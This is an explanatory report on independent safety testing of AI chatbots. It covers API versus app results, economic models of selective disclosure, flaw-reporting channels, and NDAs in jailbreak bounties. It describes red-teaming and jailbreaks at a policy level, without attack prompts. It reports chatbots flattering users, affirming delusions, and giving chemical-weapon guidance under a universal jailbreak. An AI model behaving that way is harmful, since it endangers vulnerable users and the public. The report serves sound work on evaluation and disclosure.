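# Publishing outside safety tests of AI products, and how companies answer them

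## Who tests AI products and where the results appear

Companies that make AI chatbots test them before and after release, and so do government institutes, specialist firms, academics and consumer groups. What the public learns depends on who did the testing, what they could see and who had a say over publication. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, rated OpenAI's chatbot an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment released on 7 October. OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent evaluation but did not believe that these tests reflected how its safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). The non-profit argued from a set of test accounts, and OpenAI from its own, larger-scale data on what ChatGPT displayed to users under 18.

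### Inside the company, under contract, or neither

The developer's employees have the most access to an AI product. They can test a model at every stage of training, switch off its filters, read the results of earlier tests and watch how people use the finished product. Much of this work is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. The results reach the public, if at all, mainly through the system card, which some companies call a model card. The developer publishes this document with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. One weakness of internal testing, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

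An outside evaluator is anyone who tests an AI product but is not part of the company that makes it. Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid. Unaffiliated evaluators have no such agreement and test what any member of the public can use. Companies usually call contracted work "third-party assessment", but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) classes contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

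OpenAI's red-teaming lead, Lama Ahmad, listed some forms of contracted work at a 2024 workshop: a standing network of outside red-teamers, specialist assessments such as those by government AI safety institutes, and research that the company funds or joins. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises the workshop. The main advantage of contracted work is that testers can start early. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found problems before launch, which developers then fixed.

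Contracted evaluators' access to a model varies by agreement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the range. At the lowest level, the evaluator has no access before release and can test only the commercial product, whose filters hide what the model can do and whose usage limits may leave too few answers for sound statistics. At the next level, the evaluator can question the model before release, perhaps in a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer may also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

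When a model gives no useful answer to a question about making a toxin, testers need to know whether it was unable to answer or refused. They can learn much of this from a helpful-only version and from the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before replying. With deeper access, evaluators could also retrain the model on their own data or inspect the numbers inside it as it runs, but developers often let them only ask questions and read the answers.

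Internal records are harder to get than model access. OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that its findings did not contradict the company's own results, but did not show it those results. Outside testers also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but can seldom design new ones or find out why an old one failed.

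Most outside assessment is done without this privileged access, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and relies on public products and public information. It has strengths that contracts cannot provide. Bommasani and colleagues stress the number of people willing to do it, their range of backgrounds and their independence from the developer. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a fairly typical process. The group asks the company for information before it starts, and proceeds whether or not the company answers. Where it can, it tests on accounts it registers as belonging to children and teenagers, with the product's protections on. It shows the company its findings before publication, but the company has no right to approve or edit them.

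### Testing a model and testing a product

ChatGPT for Teens is the ordinary chatbot with extra instructions, filters, default settings and screen features, according to Common Sense Media. OpenAI applies these when it knows or suspects that the account holder is between 13 and 17. Testing only the underlying model can't show whether a parent gets an alert. To a lesser degree, such testing is incomplete for any chatbot, because what the user sees also depends on the system prompt (standing instructions that the company writes and the user normally never sees), web search, moderation filters, age checks and memory of past chats.

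Tests before release also tend to have a different purpose from tests of the finished product. Before release, evaluators often want to know the most help a model could give someone who meant to do harm if its refusals were removed. Product testers want to know what an ordinary user will encounter. A reassuring result from one kind of test can be a poor guide to the other. An app may look safe because a filter catches every harmful request, but the model behind it still has the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse) may later extract it. Or a model may behave well in pre-release tests and then reach users with instructions and tools that change its behavior. Developers can also keep changing the model itself between the test and the launch.

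Two studies from 2026 measured how results differ between the chat window and the API, the programming interface through which software sends text to a model. Most researchers use the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine standard tests through both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each, between March and May. Scores through the API were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but some differences were much larger. One test measures moral sycophancy by checking whether a model takes the user's side both in a story of a quarrel and in its mirror image. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better on it through the API than in the chat window. The ranking of models could also change. On a test of social bias,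 GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in the chat window, by 90.8% to 93.9%.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the API match the app by adding publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts for the five systems that had them, but the typical gap, counted in either direction, shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning did little more. The companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the app, so part of the gap may come from different models and not from the layers around them. Either way, the API score was the wrong number for somebody who wants to know what the app does.

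Testing through the API can make a product look either safer or more harmful than it is in the chat window. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two OpenAI models, using another AI to play a user who showed signs of mania or was coming to believe a conspiracy theory. Research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and the chat window did worse. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The change of direction is harder to dismiss, and it means researchers cannot estimate a product's results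 by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that results can change under the same model name. They tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with those an earlier project had obtained in mid-August using the same conversation starters. In August, harmful behaviours had outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. A published finding should therefore include the test date as well as the product name, and a company that says it has since changed the behaviour may well be right.

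### From a finding to a public report

Testers mostly look for flaws. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred. A jailbreak is one kind of flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incident" when something has gone wrong in the real world. An incident report is an account of an incident, often by the company responsible.

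The usual way to handle a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. The practice developed in software security, where the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, became a go-between for finders and vendors. The delay gives the vendor a chance to protect users before attackers can read about the flaw, and the prospect of publication is much of the vendor's reason to hurry.

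AI testing has borrowed the idea of reporting flaws from software security, but not all of the procedures for doing it. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI with penetration testing, in which a company invites specialists to break into its systems under settled rules about whom to tell and when. He said his own procedure for flaws in AI models was essentially to write a paper and put it online. According to Stanford HAI's account, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's CERT team added that the fault may lie in the model or anywhere in the software around it, so it's not always obvious who has to fix it.

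Common Sense Media's test of the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens shows how a finding passes from testers to the company and then to the press. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no alert came. Common Sense Media sent a draft to OpenAI, which objected that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and updated a help page to say so. The testers checked their records and found accounts on both sides of the three-hour mark. They kept their conclusion and printed the objection in an editorial note. OpenAI repeated its objection to the press on the day of publication. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported the company's view that most of the testing may have ended before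 the controls were active. The note does not say how many accounts fell on each side, so readers cannot settle the dispute. Parents can now find the waiting time on the help page, which had not mentioned it before, thanks as much to the private exchange as to the published rating.

Many findings go no further than the finder or the organisation that receives them. Some finders don't report a flaw because they can't tell which of a company's addresses takes which kind of report, or because the terms of service forbid the test and they fear a ban or a lawsuit. A safe harbour, a promise or law protecting good-faith testers from both, would remove that fear. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in some reports, but under the company's rules. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations rarely pass reports on to others, although one jailbreak often works on several companies'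 models. A fix at one developer can therefore leave the rest exposed. A contracted evaluator may have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what it can reveal, and its results may appear only as a paragraph in the developer's system card. Some finders skip private reporting and post a working jailbreak on social media, where users and attackers learn of it at the same time as the company.

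### What each side stands to lose

Users have the most direct claim to know about flaws in AI products. A parent deciding this month whether to allow an app gains nothing from a flaw report that only the company sees until next year. But users have a stronger claim to know that a flaw exists and how serious it is than to know how to exploit it. Attackers can use the exact wording that defeats a safeguard until someone fixes the flaw. Developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons for the same reason.

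Trade secrets are a real concern, though a narrower one than companies sometimes imply. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who can see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word may be able to work out facts about its size and design, and that evaluators who serve several developers could carry know-how between them. They think such leaks are unlikely and could largely be prevented with the kinds of controls other industries use for auditors. In the same passage on security risks, they mention damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. A true but embarrassing finding harms the company's reputation and perhaps its sales, whereas a leaked method for bypassing safeguards endangers other people. A company may refuse to publish for either reason, and an outsider who hears only "for security reasons" has little way of knowing which one applied.

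Contracted evaluators often depend on fees from the companies they assess, and Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose those ties and find other ways of getting paid. Testers without such contracts can still receive industry money. When Common Sense Media (2026) launched its testing institute in May 2026, it named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders. It claims full editorial independence and keeps funders' current employees off its advisory board. The harsh rating for ChatGPT suggests that the funding did not make that assessment more lenient, but it is weaker evidence about milder cases or about which products get tested.

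The need for attention gives testers the opposite incentive from money. A group that depends on donations and press coverage has reason to lead with its most alarming result. Under Common Sense Media's rules, a severe harm that occurs often enough determines a product's overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere. This rule makes for strong headlines, but it is also defensible. The group argues that an average would let good marks in other areas cancel out a failure that could kill someone.

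## How selective publication can make a product look safer

A company can mislead the public about an AI product by running several tests and publishing only those that went well, even if every number it publishes is true. This is selective reporting, which means deciding which results to publish based on what they show. Economists have modelled it since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, company managers and drug makers in mind. Their models help readers judge how suspicious to be when a result is missing.

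### Why silence can count as bad news

In the early models, sellers end up telling the whole truth about their products. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but may be as vague as he likes. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. A seller who foresees this discloses the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product.

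The same argument applies to safety tests. Suppose that every company has tested its chatbot and has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If only companies above 0.8 published, the rest would average 0.4, and a company with 0.7 would gain by publishing. Once every company above 0.4 publishes, the average of the rest falls to 0.2, so the next group publishes too. This continues until only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens without a disclosure law.

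The argument that companies will publish every result assumes that outsiders can verify the results and that publishing costs nothing. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) sets out the standard model with a fixed cost, in which companies publish only news good enough to cover it. On the 0-to-1 scale, a cost worth 0.1 would lead companies to withhold every score below 0.2. A company scoring exactly 0.2 would be left with 0.1 after publishing, which equals the average score of the companies that stay silent.

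Disclosure might reveal an AI developer's trade secrets, and a detailed report might help attackers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such harms prevent full disclosure only if they are large enough to outweigh the benefits. They therefore explain a company's silence about working jailbreaks much better than its silence about a one-line failure rate.

### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

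Unravelling also depends on outsiders knowing that the company has a result. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom acknowledged this dependence and suggested treating the amount of data as unknown, but did not pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that is not a trade secret. Smith explains Dye's best-known answer in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. With some probability, a manager has no information and cannot prove it, so a manager who stays silent to conceal bad news can be mistaken for one who has nothing to report.

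Let safety again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let x be the value that outsiders assign to a silent company. A company with a result above x does better to publish it, and one with a result below x does better to say nothing. The silent group therefore includes the companies with no result, a share p of the total, whose average safety is 1/2. It also includes those hiding a result below x, a share (1 − p)x, whose average is x/2. For outsiders to be right on average, x must equal the average safety of the whole silent group:

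x = [p/2 + (1 − p)x²/2] / [p + (1 − p)x]

The solution is x = √p / (1 + √p), which gives these values:

| Chance that a company has no result (p) | Value of silence (x) | Share of companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When p is 0.5, a company that scored 0.1 can appear to have scored 0.41 by withholding its result. Outsiders judge the companies that publish nothing correctly on average, but they cannot tell which of them have bad products. More testing does not always reduce the number of hidden results. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of all companies hiding a result rises from about 21% to about 22%, because more of them have something to hide.

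p differs from one AI test to another. Few readers would believe that a large developer had never checked whether its chatbot helps people build weapons, so they should count the developer's silence on that subject heavily against it. Readers will find it harder to guess whether a company has checked that a parental alert arrives, so the company can more easily hide a bad result.

Real readers may also be less suspicious than those in the model. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and another had to guess it. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the guessers trusted silence too much unless they received repeated feedback. If readers assumed that every silent company was average, companies could safely withhold any result below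 0.5, however small p was.

Outside tests can lead a company to publish results it had been withholding. Suppose that p is 0.5 and an outside evaluator shows that a product can be no safer than 0.6. If every value below that remains equally likely, people will now expect a silent company's product to score only 0.25. A company that has been withholding a score of 0.3 will publish it, because it is better than people expect. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that such a reply can reveal that managers had been withholding the information. OpenAI's use of its own data to answer Common Sense Media's rating of ChatGPT for Teens resembles this pattern, but a company may have kept such data private for reasons unrelated to what they show.

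### What a list of tests would change

If a rule requires a company to say which tests it ran, p falls to zero for every test on the list, even if the rule doesn't require the results. Readers will no longer assume that a silent company with a score of 0.3 scored 0.41, because they know it has a score and will assume the worst until they see it. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, reached this conclusion for drug trials. In their model, a compulsory register of trials and a voluntary database of results are together enough to make every result public.

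They also found that a list gives firms less reason to run trials at all. Dye's numbers show why. When p is 0.5 and there is no list, a company that tests can expect outsiders to value its product at 0.59 on average, because it publishes good scores and hides bad ones, while a company that doesn't test gets 0.41. The difference helps to pay for the testing. With a complete and truthful list, outsiders can see which companies have no result and value them at 0.5, the same as the average tested company, so testing no longer raises the value a company can expect.

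*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that sellers choose not to test only when a law forces them to publish what they know. Enforcing such a law can also discourage testing. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models an agency that looks for hidden results and fines firms that have them. When the agency finds nothing, the public thinks better of a silent firm, so silence does less harm to firms that never tested. The best policy may therefore tolerate some selective reporting.

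This objection is probably weaker for AI than in the models, because developers also test to find out what to fix. Menghan Wang of the University of Hong Kong found evidence against it in medicine. When regulators extended compulsory publication of trial results from approved products to unapproved ones, the number of new trials rose, apparently because sponsors learned from one another's failures. Most of the increase came from trials of existing drugs, so the finding is less reassuring about tests of something entirely new. Requiring companies to run certain tests, as well as list them, would avoid the problem for those tests.

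### The best of ten runs

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then shows the most favourable pieces. A buyer who knows how many pieces exist can allow for this by assuming that the missing ones are no better than the worst one shown. A reader who sees one test score without knowing how many others exist cannot make that correction.

Publishing only the best test result can make a product look much safer than it is, even when every version tested is equally safe. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a chatbot, each on 200 fresh prompts, and every version truly fails 5% of the time. The measured failure rates will still vary by chance, with a standard error (a measure of that spread) of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve falls on average 1.54 standard errors below the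 mean, so the best run should show a failure rate of about 2.6%. (An exact calculation, without the bell-curve approximation, gives 2.8%.) If the developer publishes only that run, the product will seem to fail about half as often as it does.

The same error occurs in auctions, where it is known as the winner's curse because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth. Neither case requires bad faith. Releasing the version with the lowest measured failure rate is sensible, and if the versions really differ, the team will often pick a better one. But the chosen version's score still tends to make it look safer than it is. The team can remove this bias by testing that version again on new prompts, where in this example it should expect a 5% failure rate. Developers do not always publish the second result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents best-of-many selection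 on a public ranking of chatbots.

Companies can also be selective before testing begins, by choosing what to measure. According to *Test Design*, an economics paper on how sellers generate and disclose information, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. If a company announces that it passed an easy test, readers learn little, even if the company withheld no results.

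### How outside testers select

Selection can also make a product look worse than it is. If ten outside groups each tested one of those ten versions and reporters covered only the most alarming result, the public would hear of a failure rate near 7.4%. A company and a critic could therefore count every failure correctly and still publish failure rates that differ almost threefold for equally safe products.

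A tester can also repeat a prompt until something goes wrong. A chatbot that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A screenshot of the failure proves it can happen. For a severe harm, that may be all a parent or the company needs to know. But readers can't tell how often the harm occurs unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

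The choice of prompts matters most in comparisons. Testers often write many prompts and build a test from those that led to unsafe answers. This is a good way to find flaws. But if they used one company's chatbot to choose the prompts, that chatbot will tend to look worse than its rivals on the finished test, even if all of them are equally safe.

Testers can also choose which version of a product to report on and which way of accessing it. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o did worse through the API than in the chat window, so anyone who tried both and published only the API result would have overstated the danger to people who use the app.

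### Remedies and their limits

Testers can register a test in advance, recording the product, the prompts and how they will count failures. That makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result or change the scoring afterwards. Medicine has the most experience with such registers, with mixed results. According to *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration can fine those who fail to make legally required reports up to $10,000 a day. It rarely does so, and compliance has stopped improving.

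Registration would be harder to enforce for AI tests than for drug trials. The patients and doctors in a drug trial know it took place, but a developer can run 200 prompts in an afternoon and see the score before deciding whether to register an official test. Registration is also a poor fit for some work, such as red-teaming, because red-teamers invent new attacks as they learn how a system responds. They can commit in advance to a number of people and hours, but not to a full list of prompts.

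Reporting every run directly addresses best-of-many selection. In the example above, the ten runs together contain 2,000 answers and give a failure rate close to 5%, with a standard error of only about half a point. The number of attempts matters for the same reason, since three failures in 20 attempts call for a very different response from three in 2,000. But it is hard to decide what counts as a run. Developers abandon some tests because of software errors and use others only to try out the scoring, and a company could classify an embarrassing run as either.

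A system card can include a few bad results and still be incomplete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model by the economist Dziuda in which some senders are honest and others are strategic. The strategic senders have reason to reveal some unfavourable evidence so that they appear honest.

Readers also need to know what was tested. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reports give the benchmark, scoring method and prompting method for every score, and the version tested for each outside assessment. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety sections of model cards often warn of harmful output without giving any test procedure. Unaffiliated evaluators can't always name the model version behind an app, but they can give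 the date, access route and account settings. These details help others repeat the test, though they don't guarantee that others will reach the same model.

An error range shows how much a score might vary by chance, but the usual calculation assumes that nobody selected the score. For the lucky 2.6% run, the simplest textbook formula gives a 95% range of about 0.4% to 4.8%, which misses the true rate of 5%. A statistician who knows there were ten runs can correct for the selection. Larger tests also reduce its effect. With 2,000 prompts per version instead of 200, the best of the ten scores would be about 4.2%.

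Finally, a company can let someone else hold the test set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a comparative test from an industry consortium, keeps its prompts private because published attacks make misuse easier and make it harder to establish that developers have not trained their models on the test. Its compromise is to publish overall results and give the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Everyone else has to trust the holder that the prompts are fair and the scoring sound. The prompts also become less secret with use, because testing a company's product sends them to its servers. A developer could still submit ten versions and advertise the best, unless the holder limits submissions or publishes all the results.

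An independent holder also needs control over the final report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement for outside reviews hosted by a developer in which the evaluator keeps editorial control. The company has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions of sensitive information, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders cannot see what was redacted, so they depend on the evaluator to enforce this rule.

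## Reporting a flaw to a developer: channels, secrecy terms and legal risk

An evaluator hosted by a developer can negotiate publication terms before the work starts. Someone who finds a flaw in a public chatbot and has no such agreement must use whatever channel the company offers, accept its conditions and perhaps admit to breaking its usage rules. Researchers have proposed better arrangements since 2024. Developers have adopted some of them, but mostly for ordinary security bugs, and jailbreaks are still much harder to report.

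### Proposals for a safe harbour and a standard report

In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for outside testing. A paper from the same campaign, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), examined the policies of seven leading developers. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), reports that none offered comprehensive protection. Prominent AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but their terms still forbade researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to test whether the models threatened national security.

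Many companies promise not to sue people who look for security holes in traditional software. Researchers and companies also know roughly how disclosure should work, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards for good-faith research. The campaign wanted similar protection for people who test whether an AI model gives dangerous or biased answers.

The written rules were also a poor guide to what would happen to a tester. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that developers often claimed to support independent research without explaining which tests would break their usage policies. Many researchers hesitated to red-team OpenAI's models, although OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. Loose enforcement probably helps hobbyists more than universities, whose lawyers have to assume that the terms will be enforced as written.

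The campaign broadened in 2025, when *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, called for changes by testers, by developers and across the industry. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Testers would follow a checklist for good-faith research and file a standard report identifying the system, the time of the test, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For a bad answer, the report would also include how often such answers appear. A developer can usually reproduce a software bug by repeating the steps, but a chatbot that fails once in 20 attempts may answer correctly when the developer checks.

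The paper proposed that each developer open a programme for flaw reports, with published rules of engagement (what testers may do, and to which systems) and a promise not to take legal action against anyone unless there is evidence that they broke those rules. Many companies offer only an email address, so testers can't easily stay anonymous while discussing a fix. The paper also proposed a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company, set a date for publication and handle requests for more time.

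Adoption has been patchy. FLARE-AI, a free tool that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to shape, now provides a standard report, but its use is voluntary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. An independent clearing house is still one of their medium-term hopes. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already share some information privately under an agreement it brokered. The safe harbour has made the least progress. Companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so any legal protection those programmes offer may not cover people who report jailbreaks.

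### Twelve places to send a report

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after comparing 12 of the most widely discussed reporting systems. AI developers ran four of them and accepted reports only about their own products. The other eight were run by security bodies, incident databases and similar organisations, which accepted reports about anyone's products.

| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Fields in the form |
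|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | No | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, content reports | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | No | Yes | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | No | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | No | No | 53 |
| AVID, an AI vulnerability database | No | Yes | 13–19 |
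| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | Yes | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | 19 |
| AIAAIC, an incident repository | No | Yes | 10 |
| OECD | No | Yes | 29 |

Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous, which matters to anyone who broke a usage policy to find the flaw. Nine allow public disclosure. The forms range from seven fields to 53. Shorter forms bring in more reports, but with longer ones the recipient doesn't have to write back for missing details.

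Even the long forms can omit details a developer needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they want to know the model, its version and how the tester accessed it. They sometimes also want the tester's location, because laws vary by place. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name. GPT-4o behaved differently in the chat window and through the API, so a report that omits the access route could lead engineers to investigate the wrong one. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, so they can handle the most urgent cases first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms collect this.

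Organisations with a policy of sharing reports may not share them in practice. In the comparison, eight of the systems are credited with coordinating across organisations, including three of the four run by developers, but there was little sign that developers tell their competitors about reported flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models often has to fill in several different forms.

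FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one. It begins with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers "yes" to the last question, the form ends the ordinary process and shows advice on contacting the proper authorities, because possessing such material, even as evidence, may be a crime. According to the comparison, only one of the 12 existing systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on this.

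The other answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a thorough reporter may fill in up to 30. When the reporter names the affected model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, a security agency and an incident database. It then sends the same report to each recipient the reporter chooses, through an automated connection or an official email address. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it without retyping it. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, and a reporter who wants no help with delivery can download the file.

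Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations about the design between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Most of the 49 came from North America and Europe. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for questions they could not answer. These trials are decent evidence that people can use the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

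Sending a report to more recipients is riskier because more people then know about an unfixed flaw. The reporter can reduce this risk by choosing who receives the report, but cannot remove it. Receiving a report does not oblige anyone to act, and a company that ignores reports sent to its own inbox can also ignore a well-formatted one.

### Secrecy terms in jailbreak bounties

The nine systems that allow public disclosure include Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Longpre and colleagues compared the companies' forms for reporting security vulnerabilities. The common complaint that these two companies' bounties silence testers concerns separate programmes, which reward jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To join one, a researcher has to be accepted and sign an NDA.

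Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither quoted passage has a time limit. In the older practice of coordinated disclosure, a finder typically kept quiet for a few months and could privately warn other affected companies in the meantime.

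Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy before a fix, especially for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. There is still some case for secrecy after the fix, though a weaker one, because the fix may block the reported wording but miss a close variant, and the same method may still work on another company's model.

That is a reason to keep the method secret for longer, but not to hide the flaw's existence. Unless the company consents, an indefinite NDA prevents the public from learning even that someone found a serious flaw in March and the company fixed it in June. The terms also leave it unclear whether a tester may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

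Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Testers would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set waiting period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the protection against attackers, so a company that rejected it would need another reason for secrecy.

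Strict terms may also discourage people from taking part. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA. One wrote that the subject was within their interests but the NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its faults, especially with no guarantee of payment. A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away, but the companies could publish how many people applied and how many accepted applicants refused to sign.

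### Companies that keep jailbreaks out of their programmes

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Longpre and colleagues report more specifically that Google's programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines, and directs reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

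Google says it prefers the reporting tools inside its products because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This is partly right, since a bounty works best when an engineer can fix a specific flaw and close the report, and a model's tendency to give harmful answers may have no single fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes, its engineers would still benefit from knowing about the flaw. Its argument is therefore stronger against paying for each jailbreak than against providing an address where people can report one.

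The in-product tools, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried, are a poor substitute for such an address. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form claiming that the content is illegal. Each tool covers one particular answer and has no room to explain a method that produces hundreds of them. Google does not promise to act on reports made through either tool.

xAI's bounty terms directed reports about model behaviour to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have fixed the flaw without writing back. But a finder who hears nothing cannot agree on a publication date with the company or tell whether users are still at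 risk.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to stay silent, since a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular company's silence. The incentive may also be weaker than they suggest, because whoever reports the flaw keeps a dated copy of the email whether or not the company answers.

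In 2026 Anthropic launched a more open channel, a programme for reporting jailbreaks that make its model Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks related to weapons, for which Anthropic keeps its closed bounty.

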